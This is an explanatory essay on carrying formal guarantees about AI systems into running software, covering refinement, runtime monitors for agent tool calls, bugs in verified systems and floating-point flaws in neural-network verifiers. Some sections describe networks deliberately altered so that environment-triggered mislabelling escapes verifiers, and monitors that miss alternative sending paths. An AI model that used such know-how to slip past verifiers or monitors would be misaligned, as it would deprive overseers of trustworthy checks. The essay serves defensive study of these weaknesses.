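# Carrying mathematical guarantees about AI behaviour into running systems, and what is lost on the way

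## What a formal guarantee says and how it reaches running software

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system behaves as its designers specified. Its best-known successes are two pieces of ordinary software, the CompCert compiler and the seL4 microkernel (a microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which keeps the programs on a machine apart). Researchers now also prove theorems about AI systems, covering the outputs of neural networks, the procedures that train them, and the permission checks that stand between an AI agent and its tools. Such a theorem is about a formal model, which is a mathematical object, but people rely on a program that runs on a machine next to other people's programs. Several steps separate the model from the running program, and part of the guarantee can be lost at each one.

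A formal guarantee is a proof that a stated property holds for every case in a stated class, under stated assumptions. Testing covers only the inputs tried, but a proof covers every case in the class, including those nobody thought of. Somebody has to write the class, the assumptions and the property in mathematics, and readers have to work out what the result means. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, mention that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

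### A refund agent, from intention to machine

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for customer support. A language model reads customers' messages and the shop's order records. To request a refund, it produces a tool call, a structured request (here an order number and an amount) that ordinary software carries out. The shop places a gate, a short program that approves or refuses each request, between the language model and the payment company. The gate is part of the agent's protocol layer, which consists of the message formats, interfaces, gateways, permission checks and exchanged proofs through which an AI system acts and others check its claims.

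The owner wants the agent not to give money away, but that is too vague to prove anything about. A specification is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. One candidate is that the total refunded on an order never exceeds what the customer paid for it.

The formal model of the gate keeps two numbers for each order, *paid* and *refunded*, and *refunded* starts at zero. When a request for a positive amount *a* arrives, the gate pays if *refunded* + *a* ≤ *paid*, and adds *a* to *refunded*. Otherwise it refuses and changes nothing. The proof that *refunded* ≤ *paid* always holds is a short induction. It holds at the start because *refunded* is zero and no price is negative. A payment keeps it true because the gate has just checked that the new total won't exceed *paid*, and a refusal changes neither number. So it holds after any sequence of requests. The argument is attractive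 because it uses no fact about the language model. It applies even if the model is confused or has been misled by prompt injection (text in an email or web page that the model treats as an instruction, although its user never gave it).

A system can be proved to meet its specification even if the specification leaves out something important. An agent that refunds every order in full to anyone who asks would satisfy the specification but ruin the shop. seL4's developers likewise warn that users may expect things of the kernel that no proved property covers.

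Below the model comes the source code. The model handles one request at a time, but the shop may run two copies of the gate on two servers. Say an order cost 100 dollars and two requests for 60 arrive together. Each copy reads a *refunded* total of zero, each approves, and the customer has 120 dollars. Nothing is wrong with the theorem; the code can do something that the model cannot. (Rounded decimals in place of whole cents would open another gap at this step, and rounding is a much bigger problem for neural networks.)

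A program's behaviour depends on the compiler, the operating system and the processor beneath its source code. A proof about a program normally assumes that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Row-hammer attacks break this assumption by accessing some cells repeatedly to flip bits in their neighbours. Murray and van Oorschot point out that the theorem remains true of the model, and that the attack refutes only the belief that the machine resembles the model. Their other example is Spectre, an attack from January 2018. Before then, a careful person could have modelled a processor's cache, proved that a certain piece of bounds-checked code touches only certain parts of it, and concluded that real processors behave the same way. But real processors execute instructions ahead of time on a guess, and in doing so they touch other parts of the cache.

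Finally, people and systems outside the gate can make its records wrong. After a network fault, the payment company may process the same message twice, or a clerk may issue refunds from a dashboard that bypasses the gate. The theorem is only about the number that the gate stores as *refunded*, which in either case no longer matches the money that has left the account.

### The trusted computing base

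A guarantee's trusted computing base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the refund gate, this includes the specification, the compiler, the hardware, the database that stores the totals, the code that reads incoming tool calls, and the payment company.

Few projects list their assumptions as fully as the seL4 developers do in *What the Proofs Assume*. They take on trust about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware, and the management of its caches. They also assume that devices that write to memory directly are absent or well behaved. The proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which information can flow. The developers say they know this is false, since the model omits timing, for example. On some processors,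 they no longer have to assume that the compiler is correct, because an automatic tool verifies the compiled binary against the source.

Verification reduces what an evaluator has to check. An evaluator who accepts the seL4 proof can concentrate on its assumptions instead of reading thousands of lines of C. The public tends to read more into the proof than it establishes. In February 2018 Murray and van Oorschot counted over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", even though seL4's own FAQ explained why the proofs do not guarantee this.

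The guarantee also depends on the program that checks the proof, which must be sound, meaning that whatever it accepts is true. For most of their work, the seL4 developers use Isabelle/HOL, a prover designed to keep the code that must be trusted very small. They consider a mistake there much less likely than a false assumption about the machine.

### Which properties survive the step to code

The step from model to code is the only one that can be closed by mathematical proof. The proof must show that the implementation refines the model, meaning that the model allows everything the implementation can do. If a run is a sequence of states, and a system is the set of all its possible runs, then an implementation *C* refines a model *A* when runs(*C*) ⊆ runs(*A*), after concrete states are translated into abstract ones (a row in the shop's database, say, into the number *refunded*). The central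 seL4 proof is of this kind. It shows that, for every starting state and every sequence of events, the C code can reach only states that the specification can also reach. *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, reports that the proof took around 25 person-years. Such a proof would fail for the gate with two servers, because its double approval is a run that the model doesn't allow.

For many properties, refinement is enough to carry a guarantee from the model to the code. The refund limit is one of these, because each run can be checked on its own by adding up its payments. Let *P* be the set of runs that respect the limit. If every run of the model *A* respects the limit, so that runs(*A*) ⊆ *P*, and every run of the code *C* is also a run of the model, so that runs(*C*) ⊆ runs(*A*), then runs(*C*) ⊆ *P*, and the code respects the limit too.

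Whether an answer reveals a secret depends on what the system would have answered if the secret had been different, so no single run can show whether it does. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives that name to properties of whole sets of runs, and illustrates the difficulty with a system that holds one secret bit. The model allows the system to output 0, 1 or the bit itself. An implementation that always outputs the bit reveals the secret, even though the model allows each of its runs.

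| Secret bit | Outputs the model allows | Output of the implementation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

In the model, the possible outputs are the same for every secret, so an observer who sees an output can't rule out any secret. The implementation refines the model because both of its runs are also runs of the model, yet it outputs the secret every time.

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, had made the same point with a system that may do anything, and a refinement of it that echoes a privileged user's input to an ordinary user one step later. According to McLean, removing some of the possible outputs is enough to open a previously closed channel, even if the refinement adds no low-level detail that the model left out. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, sets out to deal with this "refinement paradox".

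The support agent could easily have this problem. Suppose the model allows it to close any conversation with either "Kind regards" or "Best wishes". An implementation that writes "Best wishes" exactly when the shop has marked the customer as a fraud suspect never sends a forbidden message, but it reveals the mark to anyone who knows the pattern.

Clarkson and Schneider also show that refinement preserves exactly those properties that stay true when runs are removed from the system. One is observational determinism, which requires that if two runs look the same to an ordinary user at the start, they look the same to that user throughout. Removing runs cannot create a pair that violates this. Generalized noninterference is not always preserved, because it requires that for any two runs there be a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other, and a refinement may remove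 the third. A bound on an average over all runs can also be lost, since a refinement of a model whose mean response time is under a second may keep only the slow runs.

This matters for AI because many of the properties people want from AI systems involve comparing runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) puts robustness and information flow in this class. Differential privacy also involves a comparison, because it bounds how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a procedure's outputs.

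The solution is to prove a version of the property that refinement preserves. Murray and colleagues did this for the seL4 kernel. They proved such a version of secrecy for the abstract specification, then combined it with the existing refinement proof to extend the result to the 8,830 lines of C. They estimate that this took about a tenth of the effort of a direct proof. The result holds only if devices do not access memory directly and the kernel does not deliver interrupts to drivers, which must poll their devices instead. It does not cover timing channels.

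Compilation raises the same issue. According to *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019), a compiler that gives the machine code the same runs as the source preserves every property that still holds when some runs are removed, including the paper's version of noninterference. If source and machine runs differ in kind, the machine code may guarantee weaker secrecy than was proved for the source.

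Properties that compare runs are also harder to verify. One technique is to combine two copies of the program into one, give the copies the same public inputs but different secrets, and prove that their public outputs agree. This turns a question about pairs of runs into a question about single runs of the combined program. Clarkson and Schneider show that *k* copies suffice whenever *k* unfinished runs are enough to show a violation that no continuation of those runs could undo. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* extends the technique to a larger class of properties, which engineers can check with tools they already use on industrial designs.

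### What a check at run time can enforce

The refund gate is a monitor. It inspects each of the agent's actions as it arrives, so nobody has to prove in advance what the agent will do. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program and halt it before a forbidden step.

The monitor observes only one run, so the policy must be a test on single runs. It can't observe future steps, so it must stop a run that violates the policy now, even if later steps would have corrected the violation. Every violation must also be detectable after finitely many steps, or the monitor would never act on it. Policies that meet all these conditions are called safety properties, a technical term unrelated to AI safety. A violation of a safety property occurs at a definite step, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it.

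The refund limit is a safety property. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not, because at any given moment there is still time to answer. "Replies to one customer do not depend on another customer's file" is not either, because checking it requires comparing runs. A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. For example, it cannot enforce "every customer gets an answer within sixty seconds", because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the agent. Schneider notes that a limit measured in execution steps would be enforceable.

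When a monitor cannot enforce a policy, it may be able to enforce a stricter one. Schneider's standard example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the second state it halts the program at the first attempt to send. A shop could likewise forbid its agent to send any message after reading another customer's file. This would stop the agent from passing on what it had read, but it would also block many harmless replies.

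The example also shows why monitors need memory. A gate that checks each refund separately and refuses anything over 100 dollars will pass fifty refunds of 99 dollars. Enforcing a limit on the total requires a running total, and enforcing a rule about order requires a record of what came before. Basin (2012) counts access rules that depend on history among the policies that a monitor can enforce. In theory the record may have to grow without end, but Schneider expects modest storage to be enough for real policies. For an agent, deciding where to keep the record is probably harder, because the total is no longer limited if every new conversation starts a gate with an empty memory.

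All of this assumes that the monitor intercepts every relevant action and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. Schneider stresses that the rule means what people think it means only if "Send" covers every way of sending a message, including ways buried deep in the system. An agent that can run commands, or write to a calendar that outsiders can read, has several ways to send a message.

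A monitor can enforce more policies if it can change a program's actions as well as halt the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that can suppress and insert actions. The paper requires that everything the monitor lets out obeys the policy, and that a run which already obeys it passes unchanged. The monitor holds an action back while the program continues as if the action had happened, then releases it once the whole sequence has turned out to be legal. For example, a shop could use this to require that each refund comes with an entry in the accounts. The refund alone breaks the rule, so the monitor holds it until the entry arrives. A monitor that can only halt the program can't do this, because it would have to refuse the refund at once.

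An editing monitor cannot always pretend that an action has happened. For example, Ligatti and colleagues point out that it cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, see whether the program misuses the reply, and then take the email back. This limit matters particularly for agents, because much of what they do involves outsiders in the same way. An editing monitor also sees only one run, so it cannot enforce policies that compare runs.

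### Where verified systems broke

Research on ordinary software has directly examined where running code departs from what was proved about it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs of their implementations. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and must keep them consistent when servers crash or networks lose messages, a task programmers often get wrong. The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the systems under a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and cut disk writes short. They also checked whether a bug in one system had a counterpart in the others, and spent more than eight months searching for mistakes in the protocols themselves.

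The study found no protocol mistakes, but it found 16 bugs elsewhere: 2 in specifications, 3 in verification tools, and 11 in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. The interface parts containing the bugs were typically a few hundred lines long.

Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang. One let clients inject commands, because Verdi's server used line breaks and spaces to separate commands and their arguments but did not mark line breaks inside an argument. A client who put a line break into a key could make the server execute two commands instead of one. Replies then fell out of step with requests, and a client who asked for the first key received the value of the second. The verified protocol had correctly copied commands that the client had never properly issued. A refund gate that read its tool calls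 as plain lines of text would have the same vulnerability. In another case, code that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code crashed because a recursive function used up the stack when a recovering server lagged by more than 500,000 requests. The proof did not cover stack memory.

One bug was in IronFleet's specification, which did not require the server to execute each request exactly once. The code did so anyway, but when the researchers disabled this with a seven-line change, the proof still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include exactly-once execution, and they added a comment to the code. A shop that ran its refunds on the altered version could pay a customer twice.

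The worst of the tool bugs made verification unsound, so every program passed, including programs that asserted a falsehood. The verifier's core logic was not at fault. Mismatched libraries in IronFleet's package crashed the prover, and IronFleet's build program missed the crash because it read only the first message in the verifier's output, while the verifier reported the crash in the second.

This evidence is limited, because the sample is three research prototypes and 16 bugs, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs deeper in the trusted computing base. It is still impressive that they found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, including ZooKeeper and Cassandra. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one. They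 do not compare the totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users. Their explanation for the difference is that a verified component fails only if its programmers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier, whereas one mistake is enough in the shim layer. An earlier compiler study that they cite found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 in the verified CompCert.

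According to the study's own table, most of the 16 bugs were in code that no proof covered, although *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) describes them as bugs in formal specifications and proofs. The difference affects the remedy, because a faulty specification needs to be corrected, while uncovered code needs testing or a proof extended to cover it. Testing and extending proofs both seem to work. The researchers' own test kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, and IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, had no shim bugs.

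Developers of software for AI agents have begun similar work but have not yet taken it as far. *S-Bus* (2026) presents a layer that coordinates state shared by several language-model agents. Its developers proved properties of the abstract algorithm for any size of system, checked small instances exhaustively, and proved further lemmas about data types that mirror those in their Rust code. They leave full refinement to the Rust code itself for later, partly because the verification tool Verus does not yet fully support the asynchronous style in which they wrote it.

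## Robustness proofs for neural networks and floating-point arithmetic

The refund gate was easy to prove things about because the proof did not depend on any facts about the language model behind it. A proof about a neural network itself is harder even to state, because nobody writes down the network's behaviour before training produces it, and "this is a picture of a stop sign" has no mathematical definition. Researchers therefore mostly prove only that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. They became interested in this because of adversarial examples, pairs of inputs that look the same to a person but get different answers from a network.

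A classifier turns a list of numbers *x*, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into a score for each label. Its answer *y*(*x*) is the label with the highest score. The classifier is robust at an input *x*₀ with radius ε if

*y*(*x*) = *y*(*x*₀) for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε.

A robustness certificate proves, for one input *x*₀ and one radius, that the network gives every image *x* within that radius the same label as *x*₀. The distance ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ can be the largest change to any one pixel or the ordinary straight-line distance. The specification is weak, since a network that labels every image "cat" is robust everywhere. Testing still can't establish it, because the region around *x*₀ contains far too many images.

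### Bound propagation on three neurons

Most verifiers prove robustness by bound propagation, which pushes a whole region of inputs through the network at once. Take a network with two inputs and three neurons. Two of the neurons are ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

The third neuron computes the margin *m* = *h*₁ − *h*₂, and the network answers "A" if *m* is positive. At the input (0.6, 0.4) the margin is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the answer is "A".

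Suppose each input may change by up to 0.1. Then *x*₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Their sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and their difference between 0 and 0.4. The ReLU units do not change either range. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the answer is "A" throughout the region.

With a radius of 0.25, the same method fails. *h*₁ is at least 0.5 and *h*₂ is at most 0.7, so the method proves only that the margin is at least −0.2. This bound is too pessimistic because intervals do not record that both neurons depend on the same input. For *h*₁ to be 0.5, *x*₁ must be 0.35, but for *h*₂ to be 0.7, *x*₁ must be 0.85.

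The remedy is to keep formulas instead of intervals and split the problem into cases. If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the margin is (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.3. If *x*₁ < *x*₂, then *h*₂ is zero and the margin is *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at least 0.5. So the network is robust at this radius too.

This splitting into cases is called branch and bound. Each ReLU unit that could be on or off may double the number of cases. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, note that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network, so no known method is fast on every instance. Verifiers still do well in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools again combined branch and bound with bound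 propagation on graphics processors (GPUs). The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

### Why the deployed network is a different function

The argument about the three neurons used real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. Rounding breaks rules that proofs rely on, such as the rule that numbers can be added in any order without changing the sum.

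*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in which the order of operations changes the result. Double precision, the common 64-bit format, keeps 53 significant binary digits, so just above 2^53 it can represent only even whole numbers. When the machine computes 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right, it rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53, both when rounding downwards and in the default round-to-nearest mode, and the result is 0. In the order 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, the result is 1. The result also depends on precision, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format.

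Every neuron adds up a list of products, sometimes thousands of them, and the programmer usually doesn't choose the order. A GPU divides a long sum among many small processors. The order can depend on the hardware, the numerical library, the available memory and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). *TAO* (2025) also lists software that merges several operations into one and variation in how the machine schedules its work. Some of these factors change from one run to the next, so the same input can produce different outputs on the same machine.

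Rounding can also destroy a property of a single function. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, which divides *x* by |*x*| + 1. In exact arithmetic, its output never decreases as *x* grows, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for an input slightly above 15.

The deployed network can produce outputs that the real-number model never produces, so it does not refine that model. The differences are usually tiny, and in the three-neuron example the margin of 0.3 is far larger than any rounding error. The question is whether a verifier can rely on rounding errors being smaller than the margin.

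### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a verifier can be sound. It is theoretically sound if its reports are true of the network in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if they are true of the deployed network. Let *r*(*x*, *E*) be the set of outputs the network can produce for input *x* in environment *E*, where *E* covers the number format, rounding, hardware, software and possible orders of addition. Practical soundness requires the margins to be right for every representable *x* within ε of *x*₀ and every output in *r*(*x*, *E*).

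Running the verifier in exact arithmetic makes it more accurate about the real-number network, but does not help with the floating-point network that runs. Many verifiers already account for their own rounding by rounding the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, so the true value always stays inside.

Szász and colleagues prove three propositions about how far this care extends to the deployed network. They consider only sums of fixed numbers, because any network contains such sums and inherits their problems.

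By the first proposition, if the verifier adds in the same order and number format as the deployed network, its interval contains the deployed result. The proof goes one addition at a time. If the two incoming intervals contain the deployed values, the outward-rounded sum contains the deployed sum, however the machine rounds. If the machine may use many orders, the verifier need only follow the order that gives the smallest result for a lower bound and the order that gives the largest for an upper bound.

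According to the second proposition, it isn't enough for a verifier to add the numbers in an arbitrary order. Suppose the numbers are 1, 1 and 2^53. A verifier that adds the two ones first gets 2^53 + 2 without rounding, so its interval contains only that number. But a machine that starts with 2^53 rounds away each 1 in turn and ends at 2^53, which is outside the interval.

The third proposition rules out an easy fix, because adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result. With 2^53 and three copies of 1.25, under rounding to nearest, that order gives 2^53 + 6, while adding from smallest to largest gives 2^53 + 4. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the extreme order is NP-hard in general, as is the closely related problem of finding the order with the smallest worst-case error. Verifiers that carry formulas do no better, because for a sum of constants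 their methods reduce to interval arithmetic, with slightly wider intervals in some tools.

### Networks altered to mislead a verifier

To test actual verifiers, Szász and colleagues took a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test dataset, and made five altered versions of it. Each version labels images normally in some environments and wrongly in others, and the environment alone triggers the wrong labels. Accuracy on the test images was 98.11% in environments where a network behaved normally and 0.11% in the others.

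Two versions depend on precision. One fails in 32-bit arithmetic and works in 64-bit, and the other does the reverse. The remaining three, called Order1, Order2 and Order3 in the paper, depend on the order of addition. The researchers ran these in eight environments, combining two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), two kinds of processor (CPU and GPU) and two batch sizes (1 and 10 images). In PyTorch on the GPU, Order1 scored 0.11% with a batch size of 1 and 98.11% with a batch size of 10. In Flux on the CPU, it was the other way round.

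Ten verifier configurations were then run on 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should certify none of them, because the network might mislabel them in some environment.

| Altered network | Where the wrong labels appeared | Configurations that missed them |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | in the intended precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
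| Order3 | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

For the precision test, each verifier received the version that fails in the format it did not use. Most configurations that missed a behaviour certified about 97% of the images, the same share as for the original network. The successes on Order1 are less impressive than they look, because two of the verifiers produced the wrong labels in their own computation.

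The precision result is the most worrying because verifying in one format and deploying in another is an easy mistake to make. Nine of the ten configurations used 64-bit arithmetic, while machine-learning libraries usually default to 32-bit. Order3 is a weaker case because its wrong labels never appeared in any environment the researchers tried. They argue that verifiers should catch it anyway, since nobody can list all the orders that a complex machine might use, and that is a fair demand to make of a proof. They also say that the altered networks would be easy to recognise on inspection, since the aim was theoretical.

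### Rounding error without a malicious builder

All five of those networks were designed to deceive the verifier. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had earlier distinguished this situation from one in which the network is fixed and not designed to deceive, and an adversary can choose only the inputs. They trained ordinary robust networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to settle every case exactly.

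Jia and Rinard took 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and adjusted the brightness until the verifier only just certified each image. At that point, a rounding error can change the result. They then searched the certified region for an image that the running network labelled differently, and repeated this for five ways of computing the network in PyTorch. They found false certificates in 82 of 320 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10. Winograd, a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation, avoided false certificates on the adjusted MNIST images because its bounds were too conservative to certify any of them. It gave a false certificate only when Jia and Rinard also chose the network.

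These images were selected because they were at the very edge of what the verifier would certify. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether an ordinary user would ever meet a false certificate. The certifier it examines is formally verified and computes in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search around every certified test image found none.

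Altering the weights changed the result. An altered MNIST network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the usual radius, but for 24 of these Murray found a nearby image that the running network labelled differently. On the altered CIFAR-10 network, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. These counts are minimums, because the search can miss cases. The certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the unaltered ones, because they behave almost identically in real arithmetic.

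For an honestly trained network at an ordinary radius, rounding seems to weaken the guarantee very little in practice, though no one has proved this. The danger arises when someone accepts another party's network because a verifier has approved it, which is the scenario Jia and Rinard had in mind.

The competition for verifiers has had trouble deciding what counts as a mistake. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it violated the property to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that the judges could therefore count two tools as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Since 2026 the judges have run each counterexample through one fixed version of a standard program. A counterexample that violates the property only to within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. The organisers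 concede that this makes the verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the implementation.

### Repairs and their costs

One repair, which follows from the first proposition, is to fix the order of operations and have the verifier follow it exactly. Szász and colleagues consider this sound if the verifier also uses the machine's precision and rounding rules. Part of the burden falls on the people who run the network, who must force the machine to compute in the same order every time. *TAO* describes the loss of performance and the engineering effort as non-trivial. The certificate would also hold for only one configuration, so changing the batch size could void it.

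The verifier's task also gets harder, because the standard file format for exchanging networks, ONNX, does not record the order of operations, and the verifier has to work from the program code instead. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code in C, ranging from single functions to whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and an incorrect one in 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

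Another option is to replace floating point with fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a whole multiple of some small unit, like a price in cents. Sums are then exact unless they overflow, so the verifier and the machine get the same result even if they add in different orders. Jia and Rinard describe a variant that runs on ordinary floating-point hardware. If the exact results are all multiples of a unit more than twice as large as any possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes the error.

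The drawback is a coarser network, and researchers know less about training and verifying such networks. In binarised networks, the extreme case, most or all parameters are either +1 or −1. The 2026 competition included three binarised networks for recognising traffic signs, with about 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. The two that kept a few real-valued parameters labelled over 95% of German signs correctly, and the purely binary one labelled 81.54% correctly. The purely binary network also received the smallest images, so these accuracies aren't directly comparable.

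Murray keeps floating point and puts a bound on the damage. The method starts from a Lipschitz constant *L*, a number that limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. In real arithmetic, an input is robust if its margin exceeds *L*ε for every competing label. A floating-point network has no such constant, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's check therefore requires

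*m* − *L*ε − (*E*₀ + *E*₁) > 0,

where *m* is the margin that the deployed network computes at *x*₀, *E*₀ limits its rounding error at *x*₀, and *E*₁ limits the error anywhere within ε. The argument goes from the deployed margin at *x*₀ to the real one, at a cost of at most *E*₀. It then moves to another input *x* in real arithmetic, which costs at most *L*ε, and returns to the deployed network there, which costs at most *E*₁. If something is left over, the deployed network gives the same answer at *x*.

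When a machine adds *n* products, the rounding error is at most (1 + *u*)^*n* − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, plus a tiny term for numbers close to zero. Here *u* is the largest relative error of one operation. This bound holds for every order of addition, so there is no need to find the worst order, which is difficult. The bound is easy to compute and is sufficient even if no order reaches it. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is about 0.02% in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic it is almost 350%, which makes the bound useless.

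The drawback is that fewer inputs pass. The last column of the table uses an additional 64-bit run of the same network, made before deployment, to measure the actual size of its rounding errors.

| Task | Certified, assuming real arithmetic | Certified for 32-bit execution | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
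| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses 27.2 percentage points and the MNIST network only 0.24. CIFAR-10 images contain many more numbers, and the radius is small compared with the overall size of the input, so the allowance for rounding is large next to *L*ε. Network size does not explain the difference, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same design as the CIFAR-10 network but loses only 1.16 points. The check takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop. It rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and, as a sound tool should, certified nothing at the usual radii for the altered networks. ERAN, the only other public tool that Murray knew of for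 floating-point networks of this size, lost most of its certificates on three of five networks in 32-bit arithmetic, even under generous assumptions.

Murray's guarantee also has a trusted computing base. The prover Rocq has checked the theorems, but the certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that nobody has verified. The checked proof covers only left-to-right addition, and extending it to other orders relies on a standard textbook result. The work leaves merged operations, hardware-specific routines and low-precision accelerators for later, though all three are common where speed matters.

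None of this has yet changed which verifiers rank highest. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, among the tools that assume real arithmetic throughout. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

### The distance to large language models

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its test problems allowed changes to only one pixel. Large language models commonly have billions of parameters, and the largest published ones have more than a trillion. Size alone may not prevent certification, since Murray cites work that uses Lipschitz constants to certify billion-parameter networks in real arithmetic.

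The architecture of language models is a bigger problem. They are transformers, whose attention mechanism multiplies computed quantities together and is much harder to bound than a ReLU unit. The competition's benchmark for transformers consists of two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers each. The team that proposed them kept them small and replaced one standard component with another because transformers are so difficult to verify. Both classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Ladner and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, that works towards verifying large GPT models.

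Low precision also makes certification harder. Hardware for large models is often designed for 16-bit or even 8-bit formats, and Murray's method certified no inputs in 16-bit arithmetic. Some accelerators multiply in 16 bits but add in 32, and Murray expects that modelling this would make useful certificates possible for such formats.

One competition benchmark concerns language, using a classifier that should recognise, for example, when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies the list. The verifier checks only the small network. It proves that the network gives the right label to every point in a box just large enough to contain a sentence and a set of machine-made rewordings. Whether a new rewording falls inside the box depends on the language model, which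 the proof does not cover.

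## Differential privacy in model training

Differential privacy compares two training runs, one on a dataset that includes a certain person's record and one on the same dataset without it, whereas a robustness certificate compares two inputs to one finished network. It limits how confidently anyone who sees the trained model can tell which run produced it. This matters because trained models give away facts about their training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in that data. An attacker who finds that a patient's record helped to train a model of cancer treatment learns that the patient probably has cancer, even if the model never reveals the record. Google has trained a language model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy, and Meta maintains Opacus, a widely used library for private training.

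Like secrecy, differential privacy is a property of sets of runs, so nobody can confirm it by watching one training run.

### The definition in numbers

Let *M* be a randomised training procedure, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

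If δ is zero, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The last column of the table applies this bound to an observer who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the record is in the dataset.

| ε | Largest factor | Highest confidence the observer can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 8 | about 3,000 | 99.97% |

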